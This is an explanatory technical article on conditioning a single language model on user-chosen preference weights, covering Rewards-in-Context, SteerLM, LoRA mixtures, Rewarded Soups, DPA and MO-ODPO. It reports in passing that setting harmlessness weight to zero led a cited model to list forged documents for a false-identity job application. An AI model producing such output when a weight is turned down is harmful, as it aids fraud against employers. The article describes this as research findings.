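# Conditioning one language model on preference weights: in the prompt or in the parameters

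## What does it mean to condition one language model on preference weights?

A language model first learns to continue text from a large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further to produce responses people prefer. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. People want responses to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals conflict on some requests. A developer who trains on one blended score fixes the balance between them for every user in advance. Multi-objective alignment keeps the scores separate. Preference conditioning is the branch of it that trains one model and lets whoever runs the model choose the balance afterwards by supplying a short list of numbers, the preference weights.

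In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) used three settings of the preference weights to test how one steerable model answered a request for popular manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical marketing strategies instead. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, it explained artificial scarcity and warned that fake countdown timers are deceptive. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained price anchoring, still with an ethical caveat.

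Suppose that an operator wants a model that is mostly helpful and somewhat cautious, and writes this as w = (0.8, 0.2), with helpfulness first and harmlessness second. These are preference weights: non-negative numbers, one for each of the m objectives, that sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the weight simplex. For two objectives it is a line segment and for three a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one objective. (Machine-learning papers also call a network's parameters its "weights", a frequent source of confusion in this field. The numbers in w are a user's choice.)

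### Four ways to state the same wish

The simplest way to condition a model on w is through the text before the request. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) use that text to give a target score for each objective. Under their usual rule, w = (0.8, 0.2) sets the helpfulness target to the highest score in the training data and the harmlessness target to 40% of the way up its range. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use percentages instead. Their template tells the model to be 80% helpful and 20% harmless, explains what each objective means, and then gives the request. Both methods are prompt-level conditioning, in which the parameters stay the same for every w. The model still has to learn how to respond to the numbers. When Lee and colleagues gave prefixes of this kind to the base model without their training, its responses barely changed.

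The alternative, parameter-level conditioning, computes some of the model's parameters from w before the model generates anything. Most versions rest on the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big matrices that multiply whatever passes through them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave such a matrix W₀ frozen and train only a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

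If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the full matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. The method rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task has a low rank, so a few directions are enough to express it. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. A constant α/r scales the product BA. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. After training, an operator can permanently add the scaled product to W₀, and the model then runs no slower than before.

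A correction this small is easy to rescale or to keep in several copies, and w can act on it in either way. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, place a diagonal matrix between the two thin ones and write the preference weights on it as singular values, here 0.8s and 0.2s, where s is a scale that the model learns for each matrix. Karouzos and Aletras train one adapter per objective and mix them:

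W(w) = W₀ + (α/r)(0.8 B₁A₁ + 0.2 B₂A₂)

The model then receives the marketing question exactly as the user typed it, but the matrices that process it have changed.

### From several scores to one

For a prompt x and a response y, the reward vector r(x, y) lists m scores, one per objective. Some scores come from reward models and others from direct checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

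Linear scalarization turns the list into one number by taking the weighted sum w·r = w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ. Suppose that version A of a model averages 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while version B averages 6 for both. At w = (0.8, 0.2), A scores higher, by 7.6 to 6.0, but at equal weights B does, by 6.0 to 5.5. The weights set an exchange rate between the rewards, so at (0.8, 0.2) one point of helpfulness is worth four points of harmlessness. The 0.8 does not mean that the answer will reach 80% of some level of helpfulness. The exchange rate also depends on the units. If the harmlessness model reported the same judgments as 20 and 60 instead of 2 and 6, B would score higher at (0.8, 0.2) as well. Karouzos and Aletras therefore standardize each reward across a group of responses to the same prompt before they weight it. They acknowledge that training then does not necessarily maximize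 any fixed weighted sum of the raw scores.

Reward models are imperfect judges, and a language model that chases their scores without restraint ends up writing worse text. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, give the usual form of the objective for a fixed w:

maximize the average of  w·r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

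Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and each assigns a probability to response y given prompt x. The average of the logarithm over responses generated by π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps responses varied and helps prevent π from exploiting flaws in the reward model, but it limits how much w can change π's behavior.

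### Judging a set of trade-offs

One version of a model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that nothing dominates. Linear scalarization does not find all of it. Suppose a third version, C, averages 7 and 4. Neither A nor B dominates C, so C is on the front among these three, but no w gives it the highest weighted sum. Lee and colleagues point out a different problem at the corners, where an objective with zero weight does not affect the weighted sum. The winner at (1, 0) may therefore give up harmlessness that it could have kept without scoring lower on the other objective.

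Hypervolume measures how much of reward space a method's results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), A and B together cover an area of 42, and C raises it to 44. Lee and colleagues set the reference slightly below the worst score of any method in the comparison on each objective. Adding a weaker method can therefore change every method's hypervolume, and figures from different papers are not comparable.

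Span, a measure of steerability, is the difference between the highest and lowest mean scores on an objective as the weights vary. A, B and C span 3 points of helpfulness and 4 of harmlessness. A wide span can come from low scores as easily as from high ones. In one test, Karouzos and Aletras had a 27-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems while following formatting instructions. A rival method that routes among separate adapters had an accuracy span of 0.767, compared with 0.483 for their method, but its hypervolume was lower (0.823 against 0.890) because the extra range was towards low accuracy.

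Neither measure shows whether scores rise and fall with their weights, so the same authors also count reversals, cases in which an objective's mean score falls although its weight has risen. Scores for a single prompt can reverse even when the means do not. In the marketing example, as the weight on harmlessness fell from one to zero, its score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8, and the all-helpfulness answer beat the balanced one on both scores. Over the whole test set, the same model's mean scores showed one reversal in helpfulness and none in harmlessness across eleven settings.

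### One training run per weight vector, and a shortcut

The direct way to serve different preferences is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which trains a separate model on the weighted sum of rewards for each weight vector w. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that the grid of weight vectors has to be fine, because a small change in preference can greatly change the best solution. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 runs, three need 66 and four need 286. Lee and colleagues' 11 runs for two objectives on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 102 GPU hours. Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed a method without reinforcement learning that in theory reaches the same optimum with about a third of the computation, but it still produces one model for each w.

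Rame and colleagues' own proposal needs only m runs. They train one specialist per reward, at the corners of the weight simplex, and average the specialists' parameters afterwards. For the running example:

θ(w) = 0.8 θ(helpful) + 0.2 θ(harmless)

where θ stands for all the parameters of a model. There is no obvious reason why this should work, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and the property it relies on fails for networks trained from scratch. The specialists, however, all start from the same pretrained model and do not move far from it. Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis, which they call linear mode connectivity, is that the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores.

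They tested this on summarization with LLaMA-7B, using one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. The averaged models scored better than a straight line between the two specialists' scores, and roughly matched a full set of MORLHF runs. Measured by the area beyond the front, where lower is better, the averaged models got 0.367 against MORLHF's 0.340 on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. That is a good result for two training runs, but the evidence is from 2023 and covers only a few pairs of rewards.

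### Training on all the weights at once

Most conditioned models instead learn from many weight vectors within a single run. The common objective takes the MORLHF formula and averages it over w:

maximize over θ the average, for w drawn from p, of  w·r(x, y) − β log [ π_θ(y | x, w) / π₀(y | x) ]

The symbol θ now stands for the trainable parameters of the one model, and p is the distribution from which weights are sampled. This is often a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour the corners of the simplex, favour its centre or cover it evenly. The prompt x comes from the training set, and y is the model's response given both x and w. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) describe the training loop in *Conditioned Language Policy*. Each step draws a prompt and a weight vector, generates a response conditioned on both, scores the response with the same vector, and adjusts the parameters so that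 high-scoring responses become more likely.

In this loop, w is both an input to the model that writes the response and the set of weights used to score that response. Without w as an input, the model could not adapt its response to the weights being used. The score must also depend on w, because otherwise training would not push the model to respond differently to different weights. The formula does not specify how π_θ receives w, and Wang and colleagues use it to train both their parameter-level models and their prompting baseline. Rewards-in-Context is an exception because it fine-tunes on text that already includes its scores rather than maximizing the weighted sum directly.

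The objective also lets us classify Rewarded Soups as parameter-level conditioning without the training for it. In the largest version of Wang and colleagues' method, the model keeps a full set of parameters for each objective and averages the sets according to w, just as Rewarded Soups does. But their model generates text with the averaged parameters during training, and each update passes back through the average, so the sets are trained to work together. Rame and colleagues train their specialists separately and average them only afterward. Their system has therefore not been trained for any w except the corners, which is why Wang and colleagues call averaging the "zero-shot" version of their method.

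Because Rewarded Soups does not train on intermediate weights, it consistently did worse there than the jointly trained version in their 2024 experiments, which used small summarization models and three rewards. It did better when all the weight was on one reward, where it is simply the model trained on that reward. Karouzos and Aletras found in 2026, with models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, that jointly trained adapters also beat averaged ones on hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness. But joint training does not always do better. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea, which does train on intermediate weights, it reached a hypervolume of 7.7 on the same two objectives, compared with 8.8 for Rewarded Soups.

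Both routes can serve the same objective, so the choice between them depends on three questions. The first is whether the route can represent a good model for every w. A prompt leaves the parameters fixed, so the network has to interpret what "80%" should change, while an adapter mixture changes the parameters by a formula chosen in advance. The second is how many training runs and stored parameters the route needs and how fast it is, especially when many users want different balances at once. The third is how the model behaves when someone asks for a balance that was rare or absent in training.

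## How does a model learn to follow reward targets written in its prompt?

A number in a prompt has little effect on a model's output unless the model has been trained to respond to it. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed six models their earlier attempts at a task together with the reward for each. Flipping the rewards, randomizing them or leaving them out hardly changed how much the models improved. Those rewards were feedback on past attempts, not targets for the next one, but Lee and colleagues found similarly little effect when they gave percentages to a model that hadn't been trained to follow them.

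To teach a model to follow reward targets, developers usually start with existing responses. They score each response, for example 6 for quality and 9 for humour, add the scores to its prompt as though a user had asked for them, and train the model to produce that response. This way, nobody has to write responses to match particular scores.

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to follow target scores for seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. They first trained a scorer on Open Assistant, a public set of human-rated conversations, after converting the ratings to integers from 0 to 9. The scorer then labelled other conversations, and the language model learned to write each response given the user's prompt and a string such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Finally, the model generated new responses to prompts with strings that requested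 high quality, the scorer rated them, and the model trained again on these responses, each paired with the scores it had actually received.

With quality and helpfulness set to 9 and everything else to 0, the 43-billion-parameter version reached 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Fine-tuning on the Open Assistant conversations without the human labels gave 79.7%, and adding the labels raised that to 96.2%. When Dong and colleagues raised the requested toxicity from 0 to 3, 6 and 9 on 100 hostile prompts, the average score from an automatic toxicity classifier rose in the right order but only slightly, from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The humour setting had a more abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, the model told one at 9 and claimed to know none at 6 or below.

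The recipe can also fail. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a reimplementation of SteerLM with GPT-3.5 as the scorer drifted far from the supervised model and reached a very large perplexity, a sign that its text had become unlikely as ordinary language.

### Labelling the data in Rewards-in-Context

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from 2024, applies the same idea to trade-offs between attributes. Yang and colleagues argue that SteerLM does not account for how its attributes compete, and that scoring each attribute with only a few integers may limit how well a model generalizes to higher scores.

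RiC begins with an ordinary dataset of prompts and responses. Each of m reward models scores every response. Because the reward models use different units, Yang and colleagues subtract each reward's mean over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation, so that 0 means average and 1.0 means one standard deviation better than average. They round to one decimal place and append the scores to the prompt:

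Input: {prompt} {marker 1} r₁ … {marker m} rₘ

The markers are short strings that identify the reward each number belongs to. They can be arbitrary codes or readable names such as "helpful score". For example, a prompt ending in "helpful score 1.2, harmless score −0.5" might be followed by a response that is unusually helpful and slightly less harmless than average.

The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes

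−Σᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | x, r₁(x, y), …, rₘ(x, y), y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th token (a word or part of one) of the response. This is the standard loss for teaching a model to imitate text, and the only novelty is the longer prompt. Bad responses can stay in the dataset, because a response with low scores is a correct example of what low scores mean. Another objective costs one more reward model and a few more tokens in the prompt.

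Bayes' rule describes what a perfect learner would take from such data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a later paper from the SteerLM group at NVIDIA, write it as

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

where a stands for the requested scores. P(y | x) is the probability of the response when nobody has requested any scores, and P(a | x, y) is the probability that the scorer would give it the scores a. The ideal model therefore draws from the responses it might have written anyway, and favours those that would earn the requested scores. If a combination of scores is rare in the data, the model has few examples from which to learn it.

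### Generating the missing responses

The combinations of reward scores that users want most are rare in the training data. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the scores cluster around the middle, and few responses lie near the Pareto front. RiC's second stage uses the partly trained model to generate more responses near the front.

Yang and colleagues draw prompts at random from the training set and give each a target with every reward at its maximum except one, which takes a random value in its range. The model answers 20,000 such prompts, and the reward models score the answers. A filter keeps each answer that has at least one score above its threshold, typically the 70th percentile for that reward, so answers from the ends of the front remain as well as those from the middle. The model then trains on these answers, mixed with a smaller number of filtered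 examples from the original data.

The prompts in this second round contain the scores the answers earned rather than the scores the researchers requested. If the researchers requested 4.0 on both rewards and the answer earned 1.3 and 0.6, the training example contains 1.3 and 0.6. The labels are therefore accurate, but the model sees 4.0 and 4.0 as a label only if some response earned those scores.

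Yang and colleagues ran this stage twice for harmlessness against helpfulness and for one of the summarization tasks. It moved the front further out than the first stage had. Most of the gain came simply from training on the new answers. Filtering them added a little, and mixing in original data made no significant difference to the scores.

### From weights to targets

A user of RiC states preference weights, but the prompt contains only the reward targets that a fixed rule computes from them.

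The obvious rule is linear: a weight of 0.8 becomes a target 80% of the way up that reward's range. Yang and colleagues found that this gave worse trade-offs, and they derived alternatives from an optimization problem. Let Rᵢ be the target for objective i, and let φᵢ(Rᵢ) be the score that the model obtains when the prompt contains Rᵢ, rescaled so that the bottom of the range is 0 and the top is 1. The problem is to choose the targets that

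maximize  Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(Rᵢ)

subject to two constraints. An objective with a larger weight must get at least as high a rescaled score as one with a smaller weight. And the scores zᵢ = φᵢ(Rᵢ) must together satisfy

( Σᵢ (λᵢ zᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ 1

with p > 1 and every λᵢ at least 1. Without this second constraint the answer would always be to request the maximum of everything. With two objectives, p = 2 and both λ equal to 1, it confines the scores to a quarter of a disc. The model can then have (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71), but not (1, 1).

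In terms of z, this is a linear function to be maximized over a convex set, one with no dents or holes, and such problems have well-understood solutions. When every λᵢ is 1 and p is finite, the best zᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)), scaled so that the constraint holds exactly:

zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / ( Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)) )^(1/p)

For p = 2 this means dividing w by its length. As p goes to infinity the disc swells into a square, and the solution becomes zᵢ = 1/λᵢ. With every λᵢ at 1, that puts all the targets at their maximum whatever the user wants. Yang and colleagues avoid this by making λ depend on the weights: λᵢ is 1 if wᵢ is at least 1/m, and 1/(m wᵢ) otherwise. The result is the rule they use in their main experiments:

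zᵢ = min(1, m wᵢ)

The paper describes this step as an approximation. This means the default rule responds to the user's weights because of how its designers chose λ, and the optimization contributes little beyond the rule's general form.

The last step turns z back into a target. Yang and colleagues assume that φᵢ is a straight line, which gives

Rᵢ = rᵢ(min) + zᵢ · (rᵢ(max) − rᵢ(min))

Take w = (0.8, 0.2) for helpfulness and harmlessness, with both normalized rewards running from −4 to 4. The helpfulness weight exceeds 1/m = 0.5, so z₁ = 1 and the target is 4.0. The harmlessness weight does not, so z₂ = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the target is −4 + 0.4 × 8 = −0.8. The rules give quite different prompts for the same wish:

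| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞ (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 2.4, −2.4 | 3.8, −2.1 | 4.0, −0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4.0, 4.0 |

The linear rule does badly because it turns a request for balance into a request for an average response. All three rules also turn a harmlessness weight of zero into a target of −4.0 (top row), which is a request for a very harmful response. In a weighted sum, a zero weight would merely leave harmlessness out. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model lists the forged documents needed. At equal weights it gives generic advice on applying for jobs, and with all the weight on harmlessness it replies that it does not understand the question. Yang and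 colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could set harmful targets deliberately, and recommend additional checks and filters.

The derivation assumes that the score on each objective depends only on that objective's target, although in practice asking for more helpfulness may well reduce harmlessness. It represents conflict between objectives only through p and λ, which nobody measures from the model or the data. It also applies the same rule to every prompt, even though prompts can differ widely in the responses they allow.

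### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two text tasks. For the assistant task, they used 160,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and public reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. For the task of summarising Reddit posts in one sentence, they used two reward models for human preference and one for faithfulness to the original post. They compared RiC with MORLHF at five weight vectors and with Rewarded Soups across the range of weights in steps of 0.1, and averaged each reward over 2,000 test prompts. A method did better if its curve of average scores lay further out, toward higher rewards.

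RiC's curve lay outside both rival methods' curves for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness, and it used about a tenth of MORLHF's GPU hours. It also did better than Zhou and colleagues' method on the two pairs of rewards where Yang and colleagues compared them. With three objectives, RiC came closer to the front than Rewarded Soups did. It worked in models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, generally better in the larger ones. RiC also worked with the image generator Stable Diffusion, where it traded the beauty of a picture against how small a file the picture compresses to.

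RiC had a clear lead on summarization, but the methods started from different models. RiC started from the original Llama model, while MORLHF and Rewarded Soups started from a version that had undergone ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The original model already scored well on faithfulness, and fine-tuning lowered that score while raising the preference scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC won because it kept the original model's strengths. That may well be right, but it means the comparison is partly between starting points. In both tasks, the reward models that labelled the training data also scored the test outputs, so the results show control over those particular scores.

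The choice between p = 2 and p = ∞ made almost no difference, and both beat the linear rule. Their similar performance is somewhat surprising because their targets are far apart at equal weights, and it matters for the main objection to reward targets.

### When no response can earn the requested scores

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* that SteerLM "may generate uncontrolled responses" when a user requests a combination of scores that no response to the prompt can earn. For example, a user might ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, but a useful summary that short may not exist. A preference weight avoids this problem because some available response always has the highest weighted sum or ties for it.

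If no response to x could earn the scores a, then P(a | x, y) is zero for every y, and the Bayes formula defines no distribution. Training has therefore given the model no correct behaviour for that prompt, and what it does will depend on how it generalizes from other requests. It might aim for scores close to the impossible pair, or it might follow one target and ignore the other.

SteerLM's last training round provides a partial safeguard by using only attribute combinations that occur somewhere in the data. But a combination that occurs for one prompt may be impossible for another, and users can still type anything.

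Wang, Lin and colleagues' own experiment does not settle how serious a problem unattainable targets are. They trained a SteerLM model on Mistral 7B, following the revised recipe in *HelpSteer* (2023), and their direction-based method beat it on helpfulness and verbosity together. To choose SteerLM's targets, they took five verbosity scores and paired each with the highest helpfulness score that accompanied it in the dataset. Every pair had therefore occurred for some prompt, but not necessarily for the one being tested. They did not compare attainable targets with unattainable ones, so unattainable targets are only one possible reason why SteerLM lost.

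SteerLM's developers concede a related point. Wang, Dong and colleagues write that the original method does not explicitly enforce the requested attributes, and their SteerLM 2.0 trains the model towards the Bayes ideal directly. For each prompt the existing model Q′ writes ten responses, and each receives a share

uᵢ ∝ P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | x, a)

Training makes a response more likely if this share is larger than the one the current model gives it, and less likely if it is smaller. The scorer spreads its probability over neighbouring scores, so a response that narrowly misses the target still gets some credit. In principle, this teaches the model to come as close as it can when a request is impossible. The published test does not show whether it does, because Wang, Dong and colleagues trained and ran the model with only one combination of target scores, the top score of 4 for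 helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Two rounds of training raised Llama 3 70B's score on MT-Bench from 8.17 to 8.28, but MT-Bench measures the conversational quality of the answers, not how closely they follow the target scores.

RiC's rule has users supply weights, which prevents them from entering an arbitrary pair of scores, and it keeps each target within its own range. But it does not check whether both targets can be achieved together. At equal weights, the default rule sets both targets to their maximum of 4.0, even though the second training stage was added because few examples in the data scored high on both rewards. With p = 2, both targets drop to 1.7, but this version assumes that the reward pairs the model can achieve form a quarter disc. For given weights, either version sets the same targets for every prompt, whether or not the prompt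 allows a good compromise.

Even so, these extreme requests did not ruin the average results. If unattainable pairs regularly produced uncontrolled output, the default rule should have done visibly worse than p = 2 near equal weights, but it did not. The model most likely treats a very high number as a request for "as much as possible", and Yang and colleagues' test with a single reward suggests that it can extrapolate like this. But an average over 2,000 prompts can hide failures on some prompts. A direct test would compare the requested and obtained scores for each prompt, separating requests that a known response satisfies from the rest.

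The rule also depends on knowing each reward's range, and in RiC the range is partly a convention. To keep a few outliers from setting the targets, Yang and colleagues replace the dataset's extremes with the largest and smallest of 50,000 draws from a normal distribution, roughly 4 and −4. This is reasonable if the normalized scores are roughly normally distributed. But a reward that is a probability between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, cannot exceed 1.25 after normalization, so no response to any prompt could reach a target of 4. A developer who replaces a reward model has to recompute the normalization, and the fine-tuned model will still associate each number with the old scores.

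RiC fails when its rewards rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues tested two reward models trained on very similar data, with a correlation of 0.60, and then verbosity and complexity rewards, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear front. They suspect that the model learns the correlation and relies mainly on one of the two numbers. The targets may also be infeasible. If two normalized scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.60, then responses scoring 4.0 on the first average 2.4 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The default target for w = (0.8, 0.2) pairs a first score of 4.0 with a second score of −0.8, which is four standard deviations below that average, so the training data would contain almost nothing like it.

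## How does a model learn to follow weights or direction vectors written in its prompt?

Preference weights, unlike reward targets, are always a feasible request, because they only rank whatever responses are available. Suppose that a model can write three summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*, which a reward model scores from 0 to 100:

| Summary | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 20 |
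| Medium | 68 | 40 |
| Long | 70 | 75 |

No summary here meets a target of 90 for helpfulness and 10 for verbosity, but any weights rank all three.

The same holds for the probabilities that an ideal model would give to its responses. For linear scalarization with a KL penalty, Lee and colleagues give the best possible model as

π*(y | x, w) = π₀(y | x) · exp( w·r(x, y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model π₀ and one has a weighted score higher by β, the ideal model writes it about 2.7 times as often. An exponential is always positive, so this formula defines a distribution for every w, whereas the Bayes formula defines none when a reward target is unattainable.

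In exchange, the user gives up control over the level of each score. Even if the request makes sense, the model still has to learn to carry it out. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, caution that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

### Preferences as directions

Wang, Lin and colleagues developed Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) in 2024 as an alternative to reward targets. The user supplies a direction vector v, whose squared entries sum to one, and a response scores v·r = v₁r₁ + … + vₘrₘ. An entry may be negative, which is useful for a property such as verbosity. A zero would only leave length out of the score, while a negative entry makes a shorter response score higher. For the three summaries above, the scores are:

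| Direction (helpfulness, verbosity) | Short | Medium | Long | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 52.0 | 78.4 | 101.0 | Long |
| (1, 0) | 50.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 | Long |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 28.0 | 30.4 | 11.0 | Medium |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 21.2 | 19.8 | −3.5 | Short |

Changing the sign of the 0.6 replaces the long summary with the medium one, which is almost as helpful and much shorter.

Apart from the sign, a direction vector carries the same information as preference weights. If we define conciseness as minus verbosity, then v = (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity ranks responses in the same order as w = (0.57, 0.43) for helpfulness and conciseness, because dividing a score by a positive constant doesn't change the order. The constant would matter in training with a KL penalty, because it would change the size of the score relative to the penalty, but DPA does not use a KL penalty.

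The scores come from a reward model with one output per attribute. It learns by regression:

minimize the average of  ‖ r̃(x, y) − r(x, y) ‖²

Here r is an annotator's ratings of a response and r̃ is the model's predictions. Wang, Lin and colleagues combined 37,000 human-rated responses from HelpSteer with UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four GPT-4-rated responses each, and rescaled all ratings to 0–100. Their reward model was the open model Mistral 7B with a linear layer on top that predicts ten attributes. They averaged four UltraFeedback attributes, including truthfulness and instruction-following, to get helpfulness, and took verbosity from HelpSteer.

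The language model then goes through a loop known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Meta had used for Llama 2:

1. Draw a prompt x and a direction v.
2. Generate n responses with v written in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message.
3. Score each response by v·r̃ and keep only the best one, y*.
4. Fine-tune the model to write y* when it is given x and v, which means maximizing the average of log π_θ(y* | x, v).

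With v = (0.8, −0.6), the medium summary would become the training example and the other two would be discarded. The prompt never includes the scores, so the model learns to associate a direction with the kind of response that ranks highest under it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained their language model from Mistral 7B, starting from the supervised checkpoint behind Zephyr-β, an openly released chat model. They drew directions evenly by angle between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71). They left out directions that reward verbosity because helpful responses already tend to be long, so the (0.8, 0.6) in the table lies outside the range used in training.

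A model that has never trained on directions ignores them, so for the first round of the loop Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a SteerLM model and had it write 80 responses per prompt at a variety of reward targets. In later rounds their own model wrote 16 responses for each of five directions per prompt, and they kept 5 of those 80. Each round restarted from the supervised checkpoint, and successive rounds alternated between two halves of the prompts so that the model did not answer prompts it had just trained on. About 15% of the fine-tuning data were original UltraFeedback responses, included to limit the loss of other abilities. They ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours.

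On 2,000 validation prompts and ten directions, DPA's front dominated the supervised checkpoint, SteerLM and the finished Zephyr-β from the first round onward, and each later round moved it further out. Zephyr-β is a demanding comparison on quality, although it doesn't let the user choose a trade-off. Its developers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. However, these scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo tend to rate answers differently. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that DPA can control the trade-off than that it produces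 better answers.

### Learning from winners and losers

DPA discards the 15 lower-scoring responses out of every 16. Gupta and colleagues' method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), trains on both the higher- and lower-scoring response in each pair.

Each training step draws w from a Dirichlet distribution and rounds it to one decimal place, which leaves eleven possible vectors for two objectives. A system instruction such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" goes in front of the prompt x to form x′. The current model writes two responses to x′, the reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the winner y⁺. The other is the loser y⁻. The reward models receive only x, so their judgments do not shift with the weights. The model then minimizes the standard DPO loss:

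−log σ( β log [ π_θ(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′) ] − β log [ π_θ(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′) ] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each ratio compares the probability of a response under the current model with its probability under the starting model, so the loss falls when the winner's ratio rises relative to the loser's. As in the KL penalty, β limits how far the model drifts from the starting model. Gupta and colleagues set β to 0.01. They found that giving π₀ the instruction made no difference.

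Suppose that response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. At w = (0.8, 0.2), A wins by 0.78 to 0.56. At (0.2, 0.8), B wins by 0.74 to 0.42. The two training examples have opposite preferred responses, but their prompts differ only in the weights, so the model can fit both only by using the weights. If A had scored higher than B on both objectives, it would have won at every w, and the pair would have trained the model to prefer better responses without training it to follow the weights.

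The loss depends on which response wins but not on the margin, so A's narrow win at (0.6, 0.4), by 0.66 to 0.62, counts as much as the clear win at (0.8, 0.2). A reward that varies over a wider range than the others would determine the winner in most comparisons, so Gupta and colleagues rescale every reward to roughly 0 to 1, which requires knowing each reward's range.

The MO-ODPO experiments used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and two pairs of rewards: helpfulness and harmlessness, and the quality and factual consistency of Reddit summaries. In both tasks, MO-ODPO achieved better trade-offs between the two rewards than Rewards-in-Context and a model trained by reinforcement learning with the same instruction. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then judged 1,000 responses at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than those of the other methods, with the smallest lead over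 the reinforcement-learning version.

In one example, a user asks for help getting a bank job under a false identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the reinforcement-learning version suggested a fake résumé with invented skills. MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed its risks at the same weight, and refused at 0.2. MO-ODPO's two answers differ less than one might expect from the weights, although advising against the plan is arguably the better way to be helpful here.

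MO-ODPO learned to follow the weights w late in training. After one pass through the summarization data, it already scored higher than Rewards-in-Context, but its results hardly varied with w until later passes. The results of Rewards-in-Context varied with w early in training and then stopped improving.

The weight sampling distribution also had strong and opposite effects on the two tasks. When Gupta and colleagues concentrated the weights near the corners of the simplex, the assistant model could produce helpful answers or harmless ones but nothing in between. When they concentrated the weights near the centre, the summarization model gave much the same summary for every w. They got their best results with an even distribution on the first task and one slightly concentrated near the corners on the second.

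### Training on the size of the reward

Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO (October 2026) trains on the weighted reward itself, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. The prompts follow their percentage template, which opens with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

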